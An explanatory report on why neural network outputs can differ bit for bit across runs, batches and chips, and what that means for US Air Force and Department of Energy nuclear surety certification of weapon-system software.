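# Bit-Exact Reproducibility of Neural Networks and Nuclear Surety Certification

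## What does it mean for two runs of a neural network to be identical?

A computation is bit-exactly reproducible if it returns the same output, identical in every bit, whenever it runs on the same input. This matters to nuclear surety, the United States military's term for the policies and controls that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Surety rests partly on certification, in which an independent team analyses a weapon system's software before it is fielded. The team examines one copy on particular machines, but the force runs other copies elsewhere, so somebody must show that the two are the same for the analysis to apply to what is fielded. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) therefore states that developers should write software that is "reproducible during compilation and during execution".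 Conventional programs can usually meet this criterion, but neural networks often cannot, because the same network can give slightly different numbers for the same input when the chip, the software library or the number of inputs processed together changes.

### How a network turns an input into a decision

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic made of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products together with one further constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple curve. *Neural Networks*, a chapter in a standard textbook on language processing, works through a unit with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 the sum is

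0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87

and the curve, in this case the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns 0.87 into 0.70. Units sit side by side in layers. In the standard design every unit takes in all the outputs of the layer before it, so computing a layer amounts to multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs. In a large network a single one of these sums can have thousands of terms.

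Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the network on new inputs after training, with the weights fixed. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from trained weights.

Inference produces a score or a list of scores (logits, in their raw form), and a separate rule turns the scores into a decision. With one score, the rule is usually a threshold, for instance "report a fault above 0.5". With several, the decision is the option with the highest score.

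A language model applies such a rule each time it generates a token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", adds it to the text and repeats. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time.

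Greedy decoding is mathematically deterministic. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the same context and model always yield the same string. On real machines, however, the logits can vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of inputs processed together, the number of chips or the chip version could alter a model's answers even under greedy decoding. Because each token feeds into the next step, one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

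These chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which contain many processors working in parallel. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains that launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, each of which is one stream of instructions. To keep that many threads busy, software commonly processes several inputs together as a batch. A kernel splits long sums among its threads, and because computer arithmetic rounds after every addition, the order of adding can change the last digits of the total.

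### The same files and the same outputs

Certification needs two kinds of identity, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. Artifact identity means that the fielded program and weight files match the analysed files bit for bit. Behavioural identity means that the fielded system gives the same output bits as the analysed system for every input.

Artifact identity is the easiest part to verify. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string, and changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the string, so a technician can compare two short strings instead of two files holding billions of weights. The developers only have to freeze the weights, which means not training the network further after the analysis. The Department of the Air Force already counts data files and external parameters as software, so a weights file would presumably fall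 under the same checks as program code.

For a simple program that executes one instruction after another on one type of processor, behavioural identity comes almost free once the files match. With a neural network on a GPU it does not. Write the output as

y = F(p, x, c, r)

where p is the program and weights, x is the input, c is the configuration (chip, libraries, choice of kernels, batch size) and r is whatever the run leaves to chance, such as which thread finishes first. A matching hash fixes p. It leaves c and r free, and y can change with either. A hash also covers only the files that went into it, so an engineer could update a mathematics library outside the certified package without disturbing the hash at all.

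*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) separates the two sources of variation. True nondeterminism, caused by r, means that a repeated run differs although nobody has changed anything. Non-invariance, caused by c, means that each setup repeats its own results exactly but two setups give different results. Engineers often call both "nondeterministic". The difference matters to a certifier because careful record-keeping can deal with non-invariance but not with true nondeterminism.

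Part of the confusion is over what counts as an input. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines the inputs, the behaviour and the observer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. A language model server batches together the requests of everyone using it at that moment. The operator, who sees all the requests, can truthfully call the server deterministic because the same set of requests always produces the same answers. A user who sees only one of the requests gets answers that vary with how busy the server is. A certifier who leaves batch size off the list of inputs could likewise see answers vary while every listed input stays the same.

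### From the same statistics to the same bits on any chip

Guarantees that two runs are identical vary in strength. To illustrate what each one covers, suppose that the textbook's single unit monitors a sensor. It takes three readings at a time and reports a fault when its score exceeds 0.5. In the laboratory's test on 10,000 recorded cases, it labelled 9,700 correctly.

The weakest guarantee is that the two copies have the same statistics, meaning the fielded copy also gets 9,700 of the 10,000 cases right. The copies could still each be wrong about a different 300 cases. They would then disagree on 600 cases, and the certifier's notes on any particular case may not apply to the fielded copy.

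A promise of the same decision rules that out, because both copies must report a fault in exactly the same cases. Their scores may still differ in the later digits. For the inputs worked through above, a score of 0.70474 in the laboratory and 0.70475 in the field lead to the same report. Near the threshold, a similarly small difference can break the promise, since 0.50001 and 0.49999 lead to opposite reports. For a language model, the corresponding promise is the same token at every step, which is much harder to keep over an answer of several thousand tokens.

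A computation is run-to-run deterministic if repeating it on the same machine with the same software produces a score with exactly the same bits every time. GPUs achieve this more often than their reputation suggests. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and found no difference between the results.

Batch invariance means that the sensor case gets the same score bits whether it is processed alone or alongside 31 others. Run-to-run determinism does not guarantee this. When Thinking Machines computed one row of a matrix product by itself and then as part of the full matrix, each calculation was repeatable, but the two results differed. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports the same problem in text-to-image models, where users had reason to expect that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, would fix the picture. *BlockLock* (2026),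 a scheme for language models, states the guarantee precisely. For any two schedules of companion requests, the logits of the protected request must be bitwise identical at every step, provided that the deployment stays the same.

Batch invariance holds only under that proviso. Cross-platform reproducibility, the strongest guarantee, removes it. The score must have the same bits on the laboratory's GPU and on whatever chip the force deploys, even with different libraries or compilers. Reproducible results on each platform separately are not evidence that the platforms agree. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) covers the case where two implementations are each deterministic but disagree with each other.

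Measurements on a single chip can establish several of these guarantees but not the last. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) tested the network accelerator in Apple's M1 chip and got identical output bytes over 200 repeats of a matrix multiplication, after recompiling the program, and in a fresh process. The first row of a batch was also bit-identical at batch sizes of 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128. The compiled program fixes the order of addition, which helps explain these results and makes them more convincing than matching repeats alone would be. They do not show whether a different chip would return the same bytes.

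NVIDIA now lets programmers choose among three levels of reproducibility for sums in CUB, one of its software libraries. With "not_guaranteed", the result may vary from call to call. The default, "run_to_run", gives the same bits on the same GPU with the same launch settings, though NVIDIA cautions in the documentation that results may differ between GPU generations. "gpu_to_gpu" gives the same bits across generations too. Even this level covers only these summing operations on NVIDIA's chips, and a network performs many other operations.

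The guarantees differ in what has to match (accuracy, decisions or bits) and in what may change between runs (nothing, the batch or the platform). When the same changes are allowed, equal bits imply equal decisions, and equal decisions imply equal accuracy. These implications don't hold when the allowed changes differ, so the guarantees can't be ranked in a simple order in which each includes all those below it. For example, the fault detector could be run-to-run deterministic in the laboratory and still decide a borderline case differently on the fielded chip.

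How strong a reproducibility guarantee a certifier needs depends on how much the fielded conditions differ from the analysed ones. A detector that always handles one case at a time does not need batch invariance. If the team tests on the same chip model and software that the force will use, it may not need cross-platform reproducibility. Cankaya obtained bitwise identical results from the same weights, even on different physical cards of the same model, by fixing the chip model, the software stack, the number format and kernel variant, the way several GPUs share the work, and the batch size. This held for all but a few kernels for weights stored as compressed integers. Fixing the conditions is therefore an alternative to stronger guarantees, as long as the conditions can be kept fixed.

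Only the network's decision reaches the rest of the system, but equal bits are easier to prove than equal decisions. Proving that decisions will always match requires showing that no possible input lands close enough to the threshold for a rounding difference to matter, and nobody can try every input to a large network. Equal bits can be guaranteed by building the system to perform the same operations in the same order with the same rounding. They also make checking simple. *DiFR* (2025) points out that when the model, the implementation and the device are all fixed, a checker can rerun the model once and test for exact equality. Otherwise, the checker has to decide how large a difference to accept.

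### Values and timing

Engineers who build real-time systems also use "deterministic" to describe timing. *Time-domain determinism using modern SoCs* (Haworth, 2019) distinguishes the data domain, which concerns what output a program produces, from the time domain, which concerns when it produces it. Variation in timing is called jitter, and the instrument maker NI considers a task "sufficiently deterministic" when the application can tolerate its jitter. The usual safeguard is a bound on worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a given processor.

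Bit-exact output and predictable timing are independent properties. A fault detector could return exactly the same bits after five milliseconds on one run and fifty on the next, or it could meet every deadline while the last digit of its score varies. The Department of the Air Force handles timing under separate requirements, which mainly concern the commands that make a weapon safe. From here on, "deterministic" refers to output values.

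## What does nuclear surety certification require to stay the same?

United States nuclear weapon systems must meet four surety standards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) gives their current wording. Positive measures, meaning design features, safeguards and procedures, must prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon involved in an accident or incident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned;
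2. deliberate pre-arming, arming, launch or release, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launch or release, both in normal environments and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised pre-arming, arming, launch or release.

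The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. None of the four standards requires software to stay identical or to run the same way each time. Those requirements come from the design criteria that each military service writes for its own weapon systems. The Department of the Air Force publishes its software criteria in DAFMAN 91-119, which requires software to be reproducible in compilation and execution.

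The phrase about digital means is new; the older fourth standard called only for adequate security. In the Department of Defense's press release on the change, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum says the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording may not bind software developers yet, because the Department of Defense postponed its effect until new implementing documents were out and the services had revised their own. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) cites the 2024 instruction, but for procedures it still cites a manual that the Department of Defense (2014) amended in 2021. DAFMAN 91-119 still contains the older standards. The delay matters little for identity and determinism, because the Air Force's rules on both are older than the new wording.

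The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) requires software to be certified before any unit uses it in operations with real weapons. The Air Force enters certified items on a Master Nuclear Certification List, the only authoritative source for an item's status. Design certification covers the item's compatibility with the weapon, its nuclear safety, the safety rules for operating it, and its technical orders. DAFMAN 91-119 addresses the nuclear safety of software, and the Air Force Safety Center decides whether a system has met the criteria.

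### One path from a switch to a weapon

On a nuclear mission, a bomber crew member might turn a switch to give prearm consent, a deliberate and reversible first step towards using the weapon. A program in the cockpit reads the switch and writes a message. A converter changes the message from one digital form to another and passes it to a control program beside the weapon. The control program checks that the conditions for prearming hold and then signals the weapon.

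The message is a Critical Signal, an action or message that readies a nuclear weapon for use or makes it safe again. Department of the Air Force rules require every Critical Signal to originate in human intent, which the crew member expresses here by turning the switch. If the crew member turns the switch back, or the system detects a serious failure, the software must send a Safing Command, which puts the weapon into a state where even releasing it would not cause a nuclear detonation. A Safing Command is also a Critical Signal, but the Department treats the human intent behind it as implicit, so an automated system may send one without waiting for an order.

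The Department treats a lost Safing Command as a safety problem, but it generally does not treat a lost prearm message as one, even though that makes the weapon less reliable. Several of the manual's strictest rules therefore apply only to software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands.

Nuclear critical software is software that can affect a Critical Signal or block a Safing Command. The cockpit program and the control program both qualify because each interprets the signal and could generate a false one. The converter does not qualify if encryption keeps it from decoding the message or meaningfully altering it.

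The classification determines which independent check a program needs. The cockpit program and the control program need a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the strictest kind. The converter needs a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) if a developer wrote its software specifically for this weapon system. A test set that ground crews use to check critical components before installing them also needs an NSATE. Any program that shares a memory partition with nuclear critical software needs an NSCCA, so a neural network with a harmless job would need one if engineers loaded it there.

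### What the independent team does

Both checks start from a plan. The team turns the certification requirements into Nuclear Safety Objectives, breaks these down into detailed Nuclear Safety Requirements, and writes procedures to verify each one. The Safety Center approves the plan before the team carries it out.

The team must be independent of the developer technically, managerially and financially, and cannot belong to the same company. The developer must wait at least three years before hiring a former team member to work on the same program. Team members sign nondisclosure agreements and keep their methods from the developer, who might otherwise write software to pass the tests.

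An NSATE team establishes that the software meets the safety requirements, and assumes that any defects are honest mistakes. It may reuse the developer's test procedures. An NSCCA team does all of this and also searches for sabotage and unintended actions, for which it must write its own procedures. It also protects its own work against sabotage and sends evidence of apparent sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

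A lighter check, Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, applies when developers change other software in a certified system and the Safety Center considers the change unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The developers can run these tests themselves.

### Keeping the program the same

Under paragraphs 4.5.1 and 4.6.2 of the Department of the Air Force's manual, an NSATE or NSCCA should end with the team recompiling the software from source code and comparing the result, bit for bit, with the file the developer delivered. The team obtains the compiler from its original supplier, not from the developer. If someone had added instructions to the delivered file that were not in the source code, the two files would differ. A match therefore shows that the machine code the weapon system will run corresponds to the source code the team has analysed.

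The comparison works only if compiling the same source code twice gives the same file. It works well enough for a network's program code, but is harder to apply to the weights because they come from training rather than a compiler. The team can compare two copies of a weights file to show that nobody altered it after delivery, but it would have to retrain the network to regenerate the file.

Under paragraph 8.3.3, the program office, which manages the weapon system, may field only certified software configurations. Verification should prove that the certified configuration is identical to the one proposed for operation, and the Department suggests a bit-for-bit comparison as one way to show this. Fielding only certified configurations is a "shall" requirement, while the rebuild is a "should". An office that cannot meet a requirement, even a "shall", can apply for a deviation.

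Other rules protect the files after certification. When developers distribute critical software on write-once discs, they must compare the copy with the original, using a different program from the one that wrote the disc. Each time the system starts, it must load and verify all instructions and initialisation files before the software runs. If the software detects unauthorised changes to its executable code while running, it must return to a safe state and stop all Critical Signals.

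This last rule might miss a damaged weight, because weights are data and not executable code. A separate rule gives some protection by requiring the hardware to correct any single-bit error in volatile memory and detect any double-bit error. Together these measures give strong assurance of artifact identity, almost as much for weights as for code.

### Keeping the machine the same

The rules above fix p, the program and weights in the formula y = F(p, x, c, r). Other paragraphs cover c, the configuration. Paragraph 5.3.1 requires the team to perform the final NSATE or NSCCA on production-equivalent hardware running the production software, or on emulations and simulations that are "demonstrably equivalent".

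The Department of the Air Force does not define equivalence down to the last bit of an output. For a conventional program that handles whole numbers and switch positions, this hardly matters. For a neural network, it is unclear whether two GPUs count as equivalent if they produce the same decisions in every test but their outputs differ in the final digits. Using the same chip model and fixing the other conditions that Cankaya identified would largely avoid the problem. A simulation on another type of chip would need either cross-platform reproducibility or an argument that the differences are harmless.

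Under paragraphs 5.1.1.6 and 5.1.2.5, software that would normally need an NSATE or NSCCA should go through it again after being re-hosted (moved to a different processor) or rebuilt with a changed tool chain (the set of programs that turns source code into machine code). This applies even if the source code is unchanged. The team should concentrate on the effects of the change. The rule exists because the same source code may behave differently on another processor or after another compiler has translated it.

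The most detailed list of what must stay the same appears in an exemption for software that the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy has already qualified for its own equipment. This software needs no separate Air Force design certification as long as it stays in an identical environment. For the development environment, the list includes processor architectures, clock rates, operating systems and compilers. Under a companion Department of the Air Force manual, some equipment likewise counts as certified only in its original, unmodified condition.

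Paragraph 5.1.3.2 applies when an update elsewhere in the system forces developers to rebuild nuclear critical software whose source code hasn't changed. They should provide evidence that the new build is identical to the certified one, "possibly by comparing intermediate build steps". Comparing intermediate steps helps because some build tools write the date or a folder name into the finished file, so two builds of the same source code differ in ways that don't affect the program.

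These paragraphs leave it unclear whether updating a GPU's mathematics libraries or driver counts as changing the tool chain. A neural network running on a GPU relies on both, and an engineer can update them without touching the program or its compiler. The requirement to field only the certified configuration would probably cover such an update, as long as the certifiers had listed the libraries and the driver as part of that configuration.

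### Keeping the execution the same

The remaining term, r, represents whatever is left to chance in a run. No paragraph explicitly requires that the same input always give the same output bits. The closest is paragraph 9.2, under which developers should make software execution reproducible. The Department of the Air Force addresses reproducibility mainly through rules on how programs run.

Paragraph 9.2 rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates some of its machine code while it runs, because the executable can vary between runs. Paragraph 9.2.5 requires software to use the same static memory map, the layout of its code and data in memory, after every start and reset. Verification should also show that the software has no configurations that depend on run-time conditions. Much neural network software compiles kernels as it runs, or times several kernels and keeps the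 fastest. A developer would have to compile and select all kernels before certification.

Under paragraph 8.15.5, software may not allocate memory after startup. A network with fixed-size inputs can reserve all the memory it needs in advance. A language model stores more intermediate results as its answer grows, so the developer would have to set a maximum length and reserve enough memory for it.

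The most explicit rule on determinism is paragraph 8.16.2, which prohibits any technique that contributes to "non-deterministic execution sequences". Its examples include dynamic memory allocation, assigning processors or cores at run time, and "any algorithm that uses random execution". The rule applies only to software that cancels a Critical Signal after a person withdraws consent or that issues a Safing Command.

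A language model that picks its next token at random would break this rule. Fixing the seed would make its choices repeatable, but the rule's text has no exception for repeatable randomness. Greedy decoding would avoid this problem.

A GPU normally hands groups of threads to its processors as they become free, which looks very much like assigning processors at run time. A network on a GPU could therefore return the same bits on every run and still break the rule, which covers the sequence of execution as well as the result. A developer might reply that the hardware does the assigning, not the software, but the manual leaves open whether that would satisfy the rule.

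Paragraph 8.2.1.4 also applies to software outside this narrow group. It covers everything that undergoes an NSATE or NSCCA, and requires developers to follow coding standards that "mandate deterministic and maintainable execution". The Department does not define "deterministic" there. A lenient reading would require a network only to reach the same decision every time, while a strict reading would require it to produce the same bits.

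Another rule requires software to represent each command by a pattern of bits chosen so that flipping two of them never produces another valid command. A network's score has no similar protection against small errors. If a rounding difference moves the score across the threshold, the software will send the wrong command in a valid bit pattern, so a check on the pattern would not detect the error.

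### Why variation matters even when the output is correct

The reasoning behind these rules is clearest in paragraph 8.8, on flash memory. Flash cells wear out after a limited number of erasures, so many devices use wear-levelling, which moves data between cells to make them all age at a similar rate. The program reads the same value from the same address each time, although the value may be in a different physical cell.

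The Department of the Air Force bans wear-levellers for stored data that can directly affect software involved with Critical Signals, even though a correctly working wear-leveller never changes an output. Its stated reason is that moving the data "degrades confidence in the verification activities". Testing the software with its data in one arrangement does not test the arrangement that will exist in the field a year later.

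Wear-levelling is acceptable only if the memory is used solely for start-up, before any operation that can affect a Critical Signal, or if developers can test the address-translation software for every possible pair of virtual and physical addresses. With 1,000 of each, there would be a million pairs, which a computer can test quickly. The Department thus objects to variation that has not been fully tested.

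The same reasoning applies with more force to a neural network on a GPU, where the order of addition can vary and change the output. Exhaustive testing is much harder there because even twenty numbers can be added one at a time in more than a billion billion orders, and the sums in a large network are far longer. A particular kernel uses only a few of these orders, so a developer might be able to list them, but the team would still have to consider how each one affects the output for every possible input. It is simpler to make the network use a single order.

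This is an argument by analogy, since paragraph 8.8 concerns memory, not arithmetic, but it suggests how the Safety Center might respond to a developer who says the differences are too small to matter.

### Which uses of AI the manual covers

The manual applies to software that handles data for targeting, prearming, arming, launching, releasing, authorising or monitoring the use of a nuclear weapon, or for making one safe. It also covers certain test equipment and facility systems, and software that interfaces with any of these. Proposed uses of AI in nuclear command and operations range from warning of an attack to guiding the weapon, and the manual covers only some of them. The table applies the manual's wording to the main proposals, but the Safety Center would make the actual decision in each case.

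| Use of a neural network | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack from satellite and radar data | Outside | It informs people before anyone has acted to use a weapon |
| Advising commanders on their options | Outside | Same reason |
| Planning an aircraft's mission | Outside | Paragraph 3.1.5.6.2 exempts mission planning software |
| Confirming the target's location before the weapon enables its fuze | Inside, NSCCA | Navigation validation is a Critical Signal |
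| Detecting faults on board and issuing a Safing Command | Inside, NSCCA | The ban on non-deterministic execution also applies |
| Testing critical components before installation | Inside, NSATE | Test software could pass a faulty part |
| Watching for intruders | Inside, NSATE or NSCCA | NSCCA applies if the network works without human involvement |
| Writing source code for a weapon system | Tool outside, code inside | Development tools need no certification, but the code they generate must meet every requirement |

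Mission planning is exempt because the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. The manual does cover software that then carries the data within the aircraft, and that software should have an NSATE. The exemption makes sense if the operator understands and endorses the plan, but the case for it is weaker if the operator copies in coordinates that a network has chosen and nobody has checked.

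Advice to commanders raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Every Critical Signal must start from human intent, but the manual has no rules about how a person forms that intent. A network could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons, and give different advice on two runs with the same data, without breaking any of the rules on identity or determinism. Other rules may apply, because the Department of Defense handles the safety of nuclear command and control under a separate, classified directive.

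The manual requires a person to start the signal to prearm or launch, so a network that decided to do either by itself would be unacceptable, however reproducible it was. The final signal to launch or release also requires two distinct human affirmations. An automated system may start safing, the process of making the weapon safe. Monitoring for faults and safing the weapon is therefore one of the few autonomous roles open to AI under the manual, and it has the strictest rules on determinism.

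Paragraph 9.6.2 bars general-purpose computers from components that affect Critical Signals, so a neural network in such a component would have to run on dedicated embedded hardware rather than an ordinary workstation or server with a GPU. Nuclear critical software also may not process input from continuously updated software, so developers who wanted to update the network continually would have to keep it separate from nuclear critical software.

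### The unfinished rewrite

The current text of DAFMAN 91-119, dated March 2020 and changed in August 2022, contains no mention of machine learning, neural networks or artificial intelligence. The Department of the Air Force describes software there as either application software that "executes sequentially" or logic for reconfigurable chips. A GPU running thousands of threads at once fits neither description well. The Department also says that the requirements generally extend to anything translated automatically from a design language, but training is not obviously that kind of translation.

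The Air Force is revising its nuclear safety design criteria. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the Safety Center brought together more than 80 weapons safety experts for a three-day rewrite. According to a photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the meeting took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year. The Air Force's publications website still carried the 2022 text in July 2026, and the new version does not appear to have come out since.

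Segura reports that the aims of the rewrite include giving developers more flexibility and keeping up with emerging technology, but Segura does not mention AI, so the rewrite may or may not settle the questions about GPUs and weights. Until it appears, a developer who wanted to certify a neural network would have to argue from rules written for conventional programs.

### The warhead side

The Air Force is responsible for the aircraft or missile, and the Department of Energy for the warhead's design. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (Order 452.1G, approved in August 2026) focuses on results. Before a weapon receives its enabling signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal environments. In an accident or other abnormal environment, the limit is one in a million per event.

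Testing alone could not establish figures like these. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For p equal to one in a billion, it takes about three billion trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent, and each trial would have to represent the whole life of a weapon. Designers therefore have to rely on analysis and on independent safety features, and the analysis is of little use if the fielded weapon differs from the one they analysed. The limits apply to the whole weapon, not to any single program in it.

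For software, the Department of Energy asks for "digital assurance", which covers measures to make digital parts meet their requirements and protect them from subversion. The public part of the order does not require a bit-for-bit comparison or mention AI. The department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) is more specific about tampering and requires contractors to assess whether weapon systems, including their components and codes, "have been subverted or corrupted". Comparing them with a trusted copy would be an obvious way to do this, but that order leaves the detailed requirements to a supplementary directive.

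The public rules for warheads, like the Air Force's, address artifact identity, but they have no equivalent of the Air Force's rules on memory maps, just-in-time compilation or random execution. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Department of Defense's new name, the agency responsible for warheads supplies a voting member to the military-led group that reviews the safety of each weapon system. Disagreements that the two departments cannot resolve go to the Nuclear Weapons Council or its safety committee.

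## Why can the same network give different outputs on the same machine?

The Air Force's strictest determinism rule bans execution sequences that vary, but a neural network's output can vary even when the files, input and machine stay the same. The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order in which a program adds the numbers. On a single machine, that order can change because threads finish at unpredictable times, or because the software splits the sum differently when it processes more inputs at once.

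### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets its size. The fixed number of digits forces rounding. In a three-digit decimal example from Thinking Machines, 1,230 + 23.4 is exactly 1,253.4, but the computer can keep only 1,250.

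Many networks use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. A leading 1 that the format leaves out brings the precision to eight significant bits. Between 256 and 512, eight bits can represent only the even numbers. The number 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 256. Therefore

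(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, each 1 is too small to change the total. In the second, the two 1s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change it. Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, which means that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

Real matrix multiplications usually keep more precision than this. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the manual for the widely used neural network library PyTorch, software typically multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running total in single precision, which has 24 significant bits. Some GPUs can round partial totals back to 16 bits to save time, and PyTorch allows this for bfloat16 by default. Even without that rounding, the grouping of additions can still change the result when the numbers are larger. In single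 precision, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218.

The software often converts the finished total back to bfloat16 before the next step, which removes most small differences. But if two totals fall on either side of a rounding boundary, they end up a whole bfloat16 step apart, or between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the value.

Each unit computes a weighted sum, known as a dot product, and the result also depends on the order of addition. A dot product with 4,096 terms takes 4,095 additions, and each one can introduce a rounding error. The size of each error depends on the running total, so a different order produces different errors. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

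Rounding errors are largest, relative to the answer, when big terms cancel. When Thinking Machines computed one row of a matrix product alone and then as part of the full product, the results differed by up to about 1,669. Each entry in that row was the sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, which mostly cancelled to leave less than two million. If the products were added in order, the running total would reach about a billion, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 64 apart. The matrices were artificial, but the sums in a trained network also mix positive and negative terms.

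### Fixed trees and atomic additions

A kernel that splits a sum among many threads must then combine their partial sums. By default, NVIDIA's CUB library does this in stages. Each thread adds up its own share, then the 32 threads of a warp, which execute instructions together, combine their totals. The warps in each larger block then combine theirs, and a second kernel adds up the block totals.

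Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, draw such a sum as a tree that records which partial sums meet at each addition. A tree for 4,096 terms always contains 4,095 additions, but the longest chain of additions that must happen one after another ranges from 12 with a balanced tree to 4,095 with a single thread. When the tree is fixed, the same inputs give the same bits on every run, regardless of which thread finishes first, because the program waits for both partial sums before adding them.

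Atomic addition removes the wait by letting many threads add to the same place in memory without overwriting each other. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is counted, but the order of the additions depends on which threads finish first.

The four numbers 256, 1, 1 and 1, whose exact total is 259, show the difference in bfloat16:

| How the program adds them | Result |
|---|---|
| One thread, from left to right | 256 |
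| Two threads with two numbers each, then one final addition | 258 |
| Four threads using atomic additions, 256 arriving first or second | 256 |
| Four threads using atomic additions, 256 arriving third or fourth | 260 |

The first two methods give different results, but each gives the same result on every run. With atomic additions, the same program can return 256 on one run and 260 on the next. In the formula y = F(p, x, c, r), the number of threads is part of the configuration c, and the order in which the additions arrive is part of r, which varies by chance from run to run.

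The order of arrival depends on conditions that a developer can hardly control. According to Cankaya, these include which warps are waiting for memory, what the chip's cache contains, and the clock speed, which falls when the chip gets hot under sustained load. In principle, a computer's temperature could therefore change the last digits of an output.

### Which operations still use atomic additions

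Thinking Machines gives two reasons why atomic additions are rare when a language model is answering a request. A large batch usually contains enough separate sums to keep the whole GPU busy, so each processor can complete a sum by itself. When a kernel must split a sum, it can, for example, divide 100 terms into five groups of 20 and add the five totals in a fixed order, with little loss of speed.

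Atomic additions are more common in training. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, which covers its cuDNN library, states that most routines produce bit-identical results across runs on GPUs of the same architecture, and all the exceptions it names are training routines. Attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier tokens, also often uses atomic additions in training.

Some exceptions affect a finished network. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists scatter_add and index_add among the operations whose results normally vary on a GPU. Both add many values into fewer slots, so several threads may add to the same slot at once. Networks that process graphs commonly use them to collect information from neighbouring points. PyTorch can substitute repeatable versions of these two, but it can only stop with an error for some other operations, including certain running totals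 and histograms. Intel's neural network library also permits atomic operations by default, so the issue isn't confined to NVIDIA's software.

Weights compressed to integers are another exception. Cankaya ran the language model Qwen 3 8B with weights compressed in two ways. One version gave identical bits on every repeat. The other did so with one kernel, but not when Cankaya switched that kernel off and the software used a second one, whose source code contained atomic additions.

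### How other people's requests change an answer

On a busy server, an answer can vary without any atomic additions. The chain of causes has four steps:

1. The number of people using the server changes from moment to moment.
2. The server processes waiting requests together, so the load sets the batch size.
3. The software uses the batch size to select a kernel and to decide how many pieces to cut each sum into.
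4. The cuts set the reduction order, which determines the rounding.

The third step exists for speed. Suppose a multiplication produces a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, and each processor on the GPU computes a 128 by 128 tile of it. That makes 64 tiles, but NVIDIA's H100 has up to 132 processors, so more than half would be idle. Splitting each sum in two would use 128 of them. A larger batch produces more tiles, so the sums don't need to be split.

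*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints code from an attention kernel that uses the batch size and the average request length to decide how many pieces to split each sum into. By the formula in that code, the kernel would split the sums for a long request into 64 pieces if the request were alone, 9 in a batch of eight and 3 in a batch of 32. Of the 83 kernels in the study that were written by AI agents and could process batches, 19 gave different output bits for the same input when the rest of the batch changed. Correctness tests usually allow small errors, so they would not catch these differences.

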